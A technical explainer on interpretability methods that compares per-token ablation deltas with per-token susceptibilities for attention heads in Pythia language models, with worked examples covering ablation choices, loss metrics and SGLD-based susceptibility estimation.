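# Comparing per-token ablation effects with per-token susceptibilities in language models

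## The question and the two matrices

Per-token ablation effects and per-token susceptibilities are two ways of measuring how much one part of a language model has to do with its prediction of one token. Both produce a table with a row for each token and a column for each part of the model. For the ablation table, a researcher removes a part and records how much worse or better the prediction becomes. For the susceptibility table, the researcher leaves every part in place, nudges the weights of one part at random, and records whether the nudges that hurt the model in general also hurt that particular prediction. Whether the two procedures give the same results is an empirical question that is still mostly open, although they sound like a rough and a gentle version of the same test.

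### Next-token prediction and per-token loss

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks, spaces or line breaks. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens for the Pythia models, a family of public research models.

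Write x for the context and y for the token that actually follows it. The pair, written xy, is a token sequence, and it makes up one row of either table. If a model with weights w gives y the probability p(y | x, w), the per-token loss is

ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y | x, w).

The per-token loss ℓ_xy uses the natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats. The loss is 0 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gives it one half, and 4.61 if it gives it one in a hundred. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,304 tokens would have a loss of 10.83 on every token. The overall loss L(w) is the average of ℓ_xy over text, and training adjusts w to reduce it.

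A single passage yields many rows, because the model predicts the next token at every position. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes training sequences of 2,049 tokens, which give 2,048 predictions because the last token serves only as a target. Neighbouring rows from the same passage share nearly all of their context, so a table with a million rows holds fewer than a million independent observations.

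### Attention heads and the residual stream

The transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream for each token position. The list begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it, and after the last layer a final matrix converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Because every part contributes by addition, a researcher can remove one contribution without removing the others, although later layers will then compute different results from the altered sum.

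Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes attention weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of the information at those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. A layer has several heads, each with its own weight matrices, and usually a feed-forward block (an MLP), which works on each position separately. A component is any part of the network with its own weights. Here it is almost always one attention head, so the tables have one column per head.

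Some heads have recognisable functions. A previous-token head puts most of its attention on the position just before the current one. An induction head continues repetitions. If a rare pair of tokens u v has occurred earlier and u appears again, the head raises the probability of v. Even so, the head may not be the natural unit of a transformer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces the behaviour of a clear previous-token head to two smaller subcomponents that act across several heads. A removal experiment in that paper destroyed attention to the recent past in every head that had shown a fair amount of it. Both matrices have one column per head, so both may split a single mechanism across several columns.

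### The Pythia models

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. They trained all the models on their data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints for each. The suite is convenient for measurements that must be repeated for every head because its weights are public, its training text is known, and it includes a range of small sizes.

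| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |

The last column is the width of either table. It grows sixteenfold between 14M and 410M but doesn't grow further at 1.4B, because the 1.4B model has a wider residual stream than the 410M model but the same number of heads. The 14M model is not in the 2023 paper. The research group EleutherAI added it later because interpretability researchers asked for a smaller model. The 14M model's layer and head counts come from its model card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*. Only 1,189,888 of its 14,067,712 parameters are outside the matrices that encode and decode tokens.

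According to the same card, the download address held a 14M model trained on the deduplicated Pile until 27 February 2026, and now holds one trained on the standard Pile. A susceptibility table computed from an old download and an ablation table computed from a new one would therefore describe two different networks with the same architecture. Van der Wal and colleagues released nine more training runs for each of five model sizes from 14M to 410M, so researchers can check whether a finding holds across runs or is specific to one.

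### What one entry means

The next two tables use invented numbers for three token sequences and two heads, P and Q. The first table shows part of an ablation matrix A, with entries in nats.

| Token y, after context x | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| "heron", after "the heron … the" | +1.90 | +0.05 |
| ")", after "(see page 4" | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| "of", after "a number" | −0.15 | +0.02 |

Each entry is an ablation delta, which is the per-token loss with the head ablated minus the loss with it intact. Ablating a head means replacing its output with zeros or a substitute output. The entry +1.90 means that ablating head P raises the loss on "heron" by 1.90 nats. This lowers the probability of "heron" by a factor of e^1.90, about 6.7, for instance from 0.60 to 0.09. Head P therefore helps predict "heron", but it slightly worsens the prediction of "of", which improves when the head is ablated.

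The second table is part of a susceptibility matrix X (also called the response matrix) for the same sequences. The researcher standardized each raw value by subtracting the head's mean over a much larger set of tokens and dividing by the head's standard deviation.

| Token y, after context x | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| "heron", after "the heron … the" | −2.1 | +0.4 |
| ")", after "(see page 4" | +0.2 | +0.7 |
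| "of", after "a number" | +0.5 | −0.3 |

A per-token susceptibility is minus the covariance between the head's effect on the overall loss and the excess loss on one token. The covariance is taken over many slightly altered versions of the head's weights. The entry −2.1 means that alterations of head P that damage the model as a whole also damage its prediction of "heron", far more than its prediction of a typical token. This is usually read as expression, meaning that the head favours "heron" in this context. A positive entry is read as suppression, meaning that the head works against y, perhaps by favouring another continuation.

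The two measurements have opposite sign conventions, so a head that helps predict a token has a positive ablation delta and, if the measurements agree, a negative susceptibility. The invented tables agree for head P on "heron" but conflict for head Q on the closing bracket, where removing Q hurts the prediction but the susceptibility indicates mild suppression.

### Principal component analysis

A table with 24 columns and several hundred thousand rows is too large to read by eye. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the rows differ most. For a table M with n rows and H columns, the first step is to subtract each column's mean from its entries. Researchers often also divide each column by its standard deviation, so that one head with large values does not dominate the others. Each row is a point in H-dimensional space.

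The first principal component is the unit vector v₁, with H entries, that gives the projections Mv₁ the greatest possible variance. The entries of v₁ are the loadings, one for each head, and the n projections are the scores, one for each token sequence. The explained variance is the variance of the scores as a share of the total variance in the table. Each later component maximizes the variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to H components.

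Suppose there are two heads whose standardized columns have correlation r > 0. The first component then has loadings (1/√2, 1/√2) and explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance, while the second has loadings (1/√2, −1/√2) and explains (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.9 the shares are 95% and 5%. If P and Q were such a pair, the row for "heron", with entries −2.1 and +0.4, would score about −1.2 on the first component, which tracks what the heads do together, and −1.8 on the second, which tracks how they differ. So a component that explains only 5% of the variance can contain all the differences between the heads. Only the relative signs of the loadings matter, since a loading vector v and its negative −v describe the same line.

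### From a new measurement to groups of tokens

In physics, a susceptibility is the response of a material to a small outside field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) applied the idea to neural networks, with a slight shift in the data, such as a little more legal text, as the field and the change in one head's expected behaviour as the response. The model was a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward blocks. The first principal component of the susceptibilities was close to uniform across heads and explained 95.34% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.14% in layer 1. In all four training runs examined, the second component had positive loadings on exactly the heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit (the induction heads and the layer-0 heads that feed them) and negative loadings on the rest. The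 paper also compared susceptibilities with ablation and found very little correlation in this small model.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, August 2025) followed the same model through training. It plotted each token sequence by its 16 susceptibilities using UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions. Different kinds of token were mixed together early in training, but by the end word endings, repeated pairs and spacing tokens occupied separate regions. The first component's share of the variance fell from 98.81% at step 900 to 95.19% at the end of training, so the heads' responses had become more different from one another.

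In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues moved to Pythia, computing susceptibilities in Pythia-14M for 780,000 token sequences, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They subtracted each row's mean over heads, linked each sequence to its 45 nearest neighbours, and searched for sets with many links inside and few leading out. They found 510 clusters. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" when they follow a subject. The asterisk appears in different clusters depending on whether it multiplies numbers or marks italics. When they rebuilt the network of neighbours using susceptibilities from other Pythia models, up to 1.4B, the clusters still held together far better than random sets. All three papers come from one research organisation, Timaeus.

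Gordon and colleagues describe the members of a cluster as tokens that follow their contexts "for similar reasons". Their argument starts from regularities in text, which they call modes and define through a matrix decomposition of the probabilities of y given x. Each token sequence is a mixture of modes, and its row of susceptibilities is, up to a constant, the same mixture of the network's responses to the individual modes. Sequences with similar mixtures must therefore have similar rows.

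The reasons in that argument are facts about text, so they would be the same for any network. The argument also does not hold in reverse, since two sequences can have similar rows because the network does not respond to the pattern that distinguishes them. Gordon and colleagues go further and take separate clusters as a sign of distinct computational mechanisms. Ablation offers another way to test this, by checking whether, when heads respond alike on a group of tokens, they also matter alike when removed. A negative result would not prove either measurement faulty, because slightly changing a head's weights and removing its whole output are different interventions, but it would make "similar reasons" harder to read as a statement about the network's mechanisms.

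### Three kinds of agreement

The question is still too vague to test, because two matrices can agree in more than one way. The ablation delta of head j on token sequence i is denoted a_ij, and the susceptibility for the same head and sequence is denoted x_ij.

Per-entry agreement means that a_ij is large in the cells where x_ij is strongly negative. It is the most demanding kind of agreement, and pooling the cells of all heads into one correlation can make it seem present when it isn't. Suppose head P has large deltas and strongly negative raw susceptibilities on every token, while the other heads have values near zero. The pooled cells will then correlate well even if the order of the tokens within P's column in one table is unrelated to their order in the other. Computing the correlation separately for each head avoids this.

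Per-head agreement is about whole columns. The tables agree in this sense if the heads that stand out, or that go together, in one table also do so in the other. This can hold even when per-entry agreement fails. For example, two heads might both matter for closing brackets under ablation and both respond to repeated names under small weight changes. The two heads would then go together in both tables, but because of different tokens.

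Measuring agreement per group of tokens fits the clusters best. For a group G with m members, one averages the ablation effects for each head, ā_Gj = (1/m) Σ a_ij with the sum over i in G, does the same for the susceptibilities, and compares the two averages across heads. Averaging shrinks independent errors by a factor of √m, so a relation too faint to see in single cells may show up in groups. In Pythia-14M, one cluster of dashes has 60 members and one cluster of prepositions has 7,071, which would give factors of about 8 and 84. The real gain for susceptibilities is probably smaller, because the estimates for all tokens use the same random draws of weights and so share some of their error.

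A group's average can also hide a head's effect on individual tokens. If a head lowers the loss by one nat on half of the group's tokens and raises it by one nat on the other half, its mean ablation delta is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. The spread within each group therefore needs checking as well as the mean.

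## Building the ablation matrix

Building the ablation matrix takes one run of the intact model and one run for each head, all on the same texts. The intact run gives a baseline loss for every token. In the run for head j, code replaces the head's output with another value before it enters the residual stream. Column j contains the ablation deltas, which are the per-token losses from that run minus the baseline losses.

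The researcher must choose what to replace each head's output with and what to measure afterwards. Either choice can change which heads appear to matter.

### Size and cost

Suppose the texts are 160 passages of 1,024 tokens and the model is Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads. Each passage gives 1,023 scored tokens, one fewer than its length, so the matrix has 160 × 1,023 = 163,680 rows. With 24 columns, it has 3,928,320 entries. Each passage is run 25 times, once with the model intact and once with each head ablated, which makes a fairly small job of 4,000 forward passes. Running the same passages on Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, takes 61,600 passes through a model about thirty times as large.

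The number of ablation runs per text is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, estimated that the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows as N^1.33 for a model with N parameters, because one run takes compute proportional to N and the number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33. They ran more than 50,000 head ablations on 34 transformers at many points in training, with 10,000 examples for each.

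The replacement is simple to code. In Pythia, each layer joins its heads' outputs into one vector, which the layer's output matrix converts into a contribution to the residual stream. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) removes a head by setting its slice of that vector to zero. Setting the matching part of the output matrix to zero would have the same effect, so this ablation is equivalent to a large change in the head's weights.

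A delta is often a small difference between two much larger numbers, so numerical precision matters. In 16-bit arithmetic, values between 8 and 16 are spaced about 0.008 apart, and many deltas may be smaller than that. Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic avoids the problem.

### What to put in the head's place

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text, chosen at random.

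*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output at position t into a mean μ_t over the reference texts and a deviation δ_t(x) for text x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces the deviation with one from a different text.

A small invented example shows the difference. The model's last matrix gives every token v in the vocabulary a raw score z_v, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

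p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u).

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of y on average over the reference texts, and 2.5 in the present context. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 2.5 and mean ablation lowers it by 0.5. If resampling picks a text on which the head adds 1.2, the logit falls by 1.3. A zero-ablation delta includes everything the head contributes, even a constant it would add in any context. A mean-ablation delta measures the value of what the head draws from this context. A resample delta also includes the harm done by information from the wrong context. If a head affected the logits only by adding to them, the resample delta averaged over many draws would be at least as large as the mean-ablation delta, because the loss is a convex function of the logits.

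Each replacement can also put the network into a state that it never reaches on real text. Zero has no special meaning for a head's output, and later layers may depend on the constant part of that output. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant head can disturb relevant components in later layers, since they all read from the same residual stream. In its pruning experiments, more components had to be kept to maintain performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because they keep activations closer to their usual range.

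Mean ablation is less disruptive, but it can still produce an unnatural vector. A head that writes two opposite vectors about equally often has a mean near zero, which it never writes. Resampling uses a vector the head produced on another input, but that vector may not fit the rest of the residual stream, for example when the head copied a name from a novel and the current text is computer code.

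The means also depend on the reference set. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position from 20,000 samples. The 160 passages above would give only 160 vectors per position, so a researcher should estimate the means from more text or pool neighbouring positions. The paper also introduces a replacement constant chosen by optimization instead of averaging.

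Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used mean ablation on 12 models, seven of them from the Pythia family, and report that their findings held under other ablation methods. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads at once and measured average performance on tasks, so their result does not guarantee that the individual entries of a token-by-head table would be stable across methods. The most direct check is to build the matrix with both zero and mean ablation and compare the two versions column by column. The second version requires 3,840 extra passes.

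### Activation patching without a matched prompt

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves a head's output on the Louvre prompt and inserts it into a run on the Colosseum prompt. If the logit of "Rome" falls, the head carries information about the landmark. The language and sentence form are the same in both prompts, so they cannot explain the change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this kind of patching over zero or mean ablation in most situations.

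Their advice is hard to follow on ordinary text. A passage from a web page doesn't come with a second version that differs in only one respect, so one would have to be made for each of the 163,680 rows. For example, testing the prediction of "heron" after "the heron … the" would require replacing the earlier "heron" with another bird, and testing a closing bracket would require removing the opening one. When the replacement comes from an unrelated passage, the topic, grammar and vocabulary all change together, so the delta shows that the head depends on the context but not on which part. Adding random noise to the token encodings produces a corrupted version automatically, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise.

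A matched run can also come from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same passage and replaces the head's output in the later model with its output from the earlier one. Because the text is identical, the delta measures how much the prediction of y depends on what training changed in that head and in the layers feeding it.

Two studies of Pythia come close to this design. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of neighbouring checkpoints between which a model acquired a skill, such as continuing a repeated string. They gave one head at a time in the earlier checkpoint its attention pattern from the later one and recorded the change in the probability of the right token. Patching the 16 heads with the largest effects recovered most of the difference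 between the checkpoints, so the later attention patterns are enough to bring out the skill. An ablation delta would need the reverse patch, from the earlier checkpoint into the later one, to test whether the later model depends on those patterns.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did patch backwards, but they copied weights from an earlier checkpoint instead of outputs. They studied heads in Pythia-14M that connect an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb", and tested how well the model's internal distances between uses of a word predicted human judgments of relatedness. The intact model explained 15% of the variance in those judgments at the end of training. Averaged over training, zeroing the heads' query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, reduced the explained variance by about 3 percentage points more than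 doing the same to control heads, and copying the matrices from the checkpoint at step 1 reduced it by about 5. A head with these matrices zeroed still writes to the residual stream, but where it attends no longer depends on the content at each position.

Two checkpoints that are far apart in training may use different directions in the residual stream for the same information. If they do, an output patched in from the older checkpoint is little better than noise to the newer checkpoint's layers. Attention patterns are probably safer to patch, because they are only weights over positions.

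### What one entry mixes together

A head can affect the loss at y in several ways. It writes to the stream at the last position of the context, and the final matrix reads that contribution directly. Later layers also read the contribution, which changes their own output. The head also writes to the stream at every earlier position, and later heads carry information from those positions to the last one.

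A previous-token head shows how important the last route can be. In "the heron … the", this head records at the position of "heron" that the preceding token was "the". When "the" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses that record to raise the probability of "heron". Ablating the previous-token head can therefore add a lot to the loss on "heron" even if its output at the second "the" has no effect. The standard procedure includes this effect because it replaces the head's output at every position. Replacing the output only at the position where the model predicts y would exclude it, but would take one forward pass per entry, or 3.9 million passes instead of 4,000.

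Pythia's layout affects the routes by which ablating a head can change the logits. In many transformers, a layer's feed-forward block reads the stream after that layer's attention heads have written to it. Pythia runs the two in parallel on the same input, so neither receives the other's output within the layer. Ablating a head can therefore change the computation only in later layers. Deltas for last-layer heads, which fill four of the 24 columns for Pythia-14M, contain only the direct effect on the logits, apart from the final rescaling of the stream. The columns for first-layer heads mix all the routes, so two equal deltas from different depths can have different causes.

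Researchers can block some of the routes. Olsson and colleagues froze the attention patterns when ablating heads in models without feed-forward blocks, so that removing one head could not change where the others attended. The logits of such a model are nearly a sum of the heads' contributions, which makes the ablation easy to interpret. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, ablated heads one at a time in Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, and also kept the original attention patterns of all the other heads. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with feed-forward blocks. Olsson and colleagues point out that an ablation can shift the inputs of a feed-forward block enough to break some of its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role there.

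Path patching lets a head's altered output reach only one chosen later component, which can separate a direct effect from one that passes through another head. The total effect, with nothing frozen, is better for comparison with susceptibilities because a change to a head's weights also acts at every position and through every later layer.

### Loss, logit or divergence

The per-token loss can be written in terms of the logits as

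ℓ = log Z − z_y, where Z = Σ_v exp(z_v).

An ablation therefore changes the loss by Δℓ = Δ log Z − Δz_y. The loss rises if the logit of y falls or if the competing logits rise. Some studies measure only the target logit z_y and omit the log Z term. Others use the difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this logit difference, partly because it can detect heads that make the right answer less likely. It suits prompts with one obvious alternative, such as "Rome" against "Paris", but most tokens in ordinary text have no such alternative.

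The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole prediction before and after ablation. If p is the intact distribution and q the distribution after ablation, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)].

The KL divergence D_KL(intact ‖ ablated) between the models' next-token distributions is the ablation delta averaged over every possible next token, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. It is never negative, and it does not depend on the token that actually came next, so two different tokens after the same context would receive the same value. It therefore measures how much a head changes the prediction, but not whether the head helps or harms it.

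Loss is the natural choice for the ablation matrix, since susceptibilities also use the per-token loss. Its main drawback is saturation. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit of y by 1 and leaves the other logits alone. The loss rises by 0.93 nats if y had a probability of 0.10, but by only 0.017 nats if it had a probability of 0.99. The same change in the logits produces deltas that differ by a factor of 55, so a row's entries depend partly on the probability of y before the ablation.

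The choice of metric can change the answer to a scientific question. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy on such tasks more than ablating induction heads did. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more to shrink the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Earlier researchers had called both measures in-context learning. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute after the forward pass.

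### Nine heads in Pythia-1B

In one of Xu's ablation experiments, the loss barely changed while the correct token's logit fell substantially. Xu grouped heads whose attention tended to be sharply focused on the same examples, then chose five groups, from three models, to test by ablation, a step Xu calls closure. One group, in Pythia-1B, had nine heads in the first four layers. Zeroing all nine on 2,000 examples of natural text raised the mean loss by only 0.05 nats, from 5.955 to 6.005, but lowered the mean logit of the correct token by 3.00, from 12.19 to 9.19.

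Xu interprets the gap as redundancy. In this interpretation, the nine heads matter for predicting the right token, but after ablation, later parts of the network reconstruct enough of the heads' output to keep the loss from rising much.

A simpler explanation is possible because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A fall in one logit therefore means little unless we know how the others changed. For Xu's averages, the loss equation gives Δ log Z = 0.05 − 3.00 = −2.95. If every logit had fallen by 2.95, and the correct token's by a further 0.05 on average, the reported figures would look much the same without any later head compensating for the ablation. Such a shift can happen when the vectors for all tokens in the final matrix share a direction and the ablation changes the residual stream along it.

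The share of examples in which the model ranked the correct token first fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the nine heads clearly affect some predictions. A uniform shift cannot be the only effect, because it would leave the ranking of the tokens unchanged.

The average loss may understate this damage. A mean of 5.955 nats is very high for a model that is right 28% of the time, and implies a loss of roughly 8 nats on the tokens it gets wrong. When a model is confidently wrong, damage that makes its prediction less definite can lower the loss. Xu's controls are consistent with this: zeroing random sets of nine heads reduced the loss by 0.24 nats on average. Zeroing the nine chosen heads therefore left the loss about 0.29 nats higher than zeroing random ones did, and the small net increase may combine real harm on some tokens with gains on others. Redundancy is still possible, but a gap between the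 logit and the loss is weak evidence for it. It would be better evidence if later heads contributed more to the correct token after the ablation. A researcher who uses the target logit should at least subtract the mean logit over the vocabulary first, as Olsson and colleagues did when they measured how strongly heads copy tokens.

Later heads do compensate for ablated heads elsewhere, which shrinks ablation deltas. Researchers have found backup heads that have little effect until another head is ablated, then take over part of its function. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit of y and a backup restores 1.4 after the ablation, the measured loss is only 0.6. This matches the 70% recovery that Heimersheim and Nanda cite from earlier work. Two heads that can each replace the other may both have small deltas, even though the model needs at least one of them. This may partly explain why Rivière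 and Trott found effects about 30 times smaller in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-14M, since the larger model has 16 times as many heads. A small entry can therefore mean either that a head does nothing for a token or that other heads can do the same work.

### Heavy tails and the first position

Most heads have little effect on most tokens. A head that closes brackets matters when a bracket is due, so its column is likely to hold many values near zero and a few large ones. The column is also skewed, because an ablation can lower a token's loss no further than zero but can raise it by any amount.

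Researchers have used these extreme entries to identify what heads do. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) mean-ablated each head of a two-layer model with 16 heads, searched 100,000 text samples, and kept the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. For one head in the second layer, 98% of these tokens closed a bracket, a quotation or a similar pair. For another head, the automatic classification covered only 23% of the tokens, although manual inspection suggested that many of the rest were similar. The method is good at finding a head's clearest function, but it provides little information about the head's small effects on other tokens.

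The same extremes can dominate summaries of the whole matrix. Suppose 1% of the entries in a column equal 2 nats and the rest scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. That 1% accounts for about 94% of the column's sum of squares, so a mean, a variance or a principal component would mostly reflect those tokens. Researchers should look at each column's quantiles before computing these summaries, and check whether the result holds when they cap the largest values.

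Heads that attend mostly to the first position of a text need separate treatment. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* explains that a head may attend there when no other token gives it a strong signal. The head then writes nearly the same vector in many contexts. Mean ablation hardly changes this output, but zero ablation removes a constant that later layers may depend on. The entries in the head's column can therefore be close to zero under mean ablation and large under zero ablation.

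Heads that attend to the first token can still affect a model's accuracy. Xu took the heads that do this at the end of Pythia-1B's training and zeroed them at earlier checkpoints. By step 3,000, removing them already reduced accuracy by 8 standard deviations more than removing random heads, even though their preference for the first token was still far below Xu's threshold for a first-token head. Xu used zero ablation, which removes both the constant part of a head's output and the information it carries about the context. Mean ablation of the same heads would separate these two effects.

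Ablating a head at the first position can also disturb predictions throughout the passage, because many later heads attend to that position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* leaves it untouched because it holds the same marker in every text and so carries no information about the input. This reasoning applies to the ablation matrix only if every passage begins with the same token. If passages start mid-document, the first position does carry information, and leaving it untouched preserves a small part of each head's normal output.

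## Building the susceptibility matrix

Ablation changes a head in one large, fixed way, whereas a susceptibility comes from many small random changes to the head's weights. Computing susceptibilities requires a rule for choosing those changes and a formula that turns the results into one number for each token and head.

### The localized posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a posterior is a probability distribution over a model's weights that gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. Sampling from the posterior of a whole language model is not feasible, and the samples would describe many possible networks instead of the trained one. Baker and colleagues therefore use a localized posterior, which favours low loss but stays close to the trained weights w*:

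p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² }.

Here L_n(w) is the average loss on n samples of text, which estimates the overall loss L(w). The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution avoids weights with high loss. Because n and β appear only as a product, researchers choose a single value for nβ. The localization strength γ sets the penalty for moving away from w*.

With γ = 300 and no loss term, each weight would vary around its trained value with a standard deviation of 1/√300, about 0.058. The loss term makes changes that raise the loss less probable. At nβ = 30, weights that raise the overall loss by 0.1 nats are e⁻³, or 5%, as probable as equally distant weights that leave it unchanged. At nβ = 3, they are 74% as probable.

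To study one head, the researcher splits the weights into w = (u, v), where v contains the head's weights and u contains all the others. The weights in u stay at their trained values u*, while v varies. In Pythia-14M, a head's four matrices hold 16,384 weights, so v can vary in 16,384 independent directions.

### Sampling with one head free

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws weights from this distribution approximately. It resembles ordinary training with added noise. In its standard form, each step updates the free weights by

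w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇L_n(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*) ] + √ε ξ_t,

where ε is the step size, ∇L_n is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of text, and ξ_t is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. The gradient term pushes the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. If the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the weights visit each region about as often as the localized posterior requires.

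A run of this kind is called a chain, and the weights saved from it are called draws. For each head, the researcher starts several chains at w* and computes the loss on every token sequence at every draw. The heads cannot share draws, because each head's column requires samples in which only that head's weights have changed.

### From draws to one entry

The quantity attached to a head is called its observable. For a component C, Baker and colleagues define it as

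φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [ L(w) − L(w*) ].

The Dirac delta δ(u − u*) restricts averages to weights whose u part equals u*. The bracketed term is the rise in overall loss caused by the change in the head. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains that the average of φ_C measures how far the head's weights can vary without much harm to the model's predictions.

With this observable, the per-token susceptibility is

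χ_xy = −Cov[ φ_C, ℓ_xy − L ].

The excess loss ℓ_xy − L is the loss on y after x minus the overall loss at the same weights. The next table gives invented values for four draws of head P. Losses are in nats, measured as increases from their values at w*.

| Draw | Overall loss | Loss on "heron" | Loss on ")" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
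| 4 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The covariance of two columns is the mean of their products minus the product of their means. For the overall loss and the loss on "heron", it is 0.008875 − 0.006 = 0.002875. The variance of the overall loss is 0.00035. Because the formula uses the excess loss, we subtract this variance from the covariance, so the susceptibility of head P for "heron" is −(0.002875 − 0.00035) = −0.002525. The same calculation for the closing bracket gives −(0.0002 − 0.00035) = +0.00015.

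Repeating this for every token sequence and head fills the matrix X. Researchers then usually standardize each column.

### Why this covariance is a response to the data

The same number has a second meaning, which explains the name. Suppose the training data contain slightly more of the sequence xy. A fraction h of the data is now xy, and the remaining 1 − h follows the original distribution q. The overall loss becomes

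L^h(w) = (1 − h) L(w) + h ℓ_xy(w) = L(w) + h [ ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) ].

The posterior contains the factor exp{−nβ L(w)}, so replacing L with L^h multiplies the probability of each w by exp{−nβh Δ(w)}, where Δ = ℓ_xy − L is the excess loss. For small h, this factor is about 1 − nβh Δ(w). The replacement shifts probability from weights that predict xy relatively badly to weights that predict it relatively well.

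Writing ⟨·⟩ for an average over the original posterior, the new average of φ_C is

⟨φ_C (1 − nβh Δ)⟩ / ⟨1 − nβh Δ⟩ ≈ ⟨φ_C⟩ − nβh ( ⟨φ_C Δ⟩ − ⟨φ_C⟩⟨Δ⟩ ).

The bracket on the right is the covariance of φ_C and Δ. The average therefore changes at a rate of −nβ Cov[φ_C, Δ] per unit of h, and dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility. The susceptibility is a first-order response because the approximation ignores terms in h² and above. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) illustrates this with a cloud of sampled weights. Changing the data makes some points count more and others count less, and the average of the observable changes only if the observable covaries with the excess loss.

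We can calculate this change from the fluctuations around the original model, without retraining. In the invented example, with nβ = 3 and one per cent of the data replaced by the "heron" sequence, the average rise in the overall loss would change by 3 × 0.01 × (−0.002525), from 0.03 to about 0.0299. Extra copies of the sequence would slightly reduce head P's freedom to vary.

If the data shift towards another distribution q′, such as legal text, the susceptibility to that shift is the average of the per-token susceptibilities χ_xy over sequences from q′. To check their estimates, Baker and colleagues measured how each head responded to replacing 10% of the data with text from a particular dataset, and compared the result with the head's average per-token susceptibility on that dataset. The correlation was 0.958, and the fitted slope was 9.794, close to the 10 that the theory predicts for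 a 10% mixture. This supports the averages, but single entries could still have large errors that cancel out in the average.

If q′ is the original distribution q, nothing changes, so the average of χ_xy over q must be zero. Wang and Murfet add that the responses to shifts in the data determine χ_xy only up to a constant that is the same for all tokens. Differences between tokens within a column are therefore more meaningful than the position of zero.

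### Expression and suppression

In Baker and colleagues' interpretation, changes to a head that raise the overall loss tend to make y less probable if the standardized entry is negative (expression) and more probable if it is positive (suppression). The overall loss need not change much in either case. Wang and colleagues give the example of a change that improves predictions on code but worsens them on poetry.

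Ablation deltas have the opposite sign convention, so a head's two columns are negatively correlated when the two measurements agree. Researchers can multiply X by −1 before the comparison so that agreement gives a positive correlation, but they need to report the sign change.

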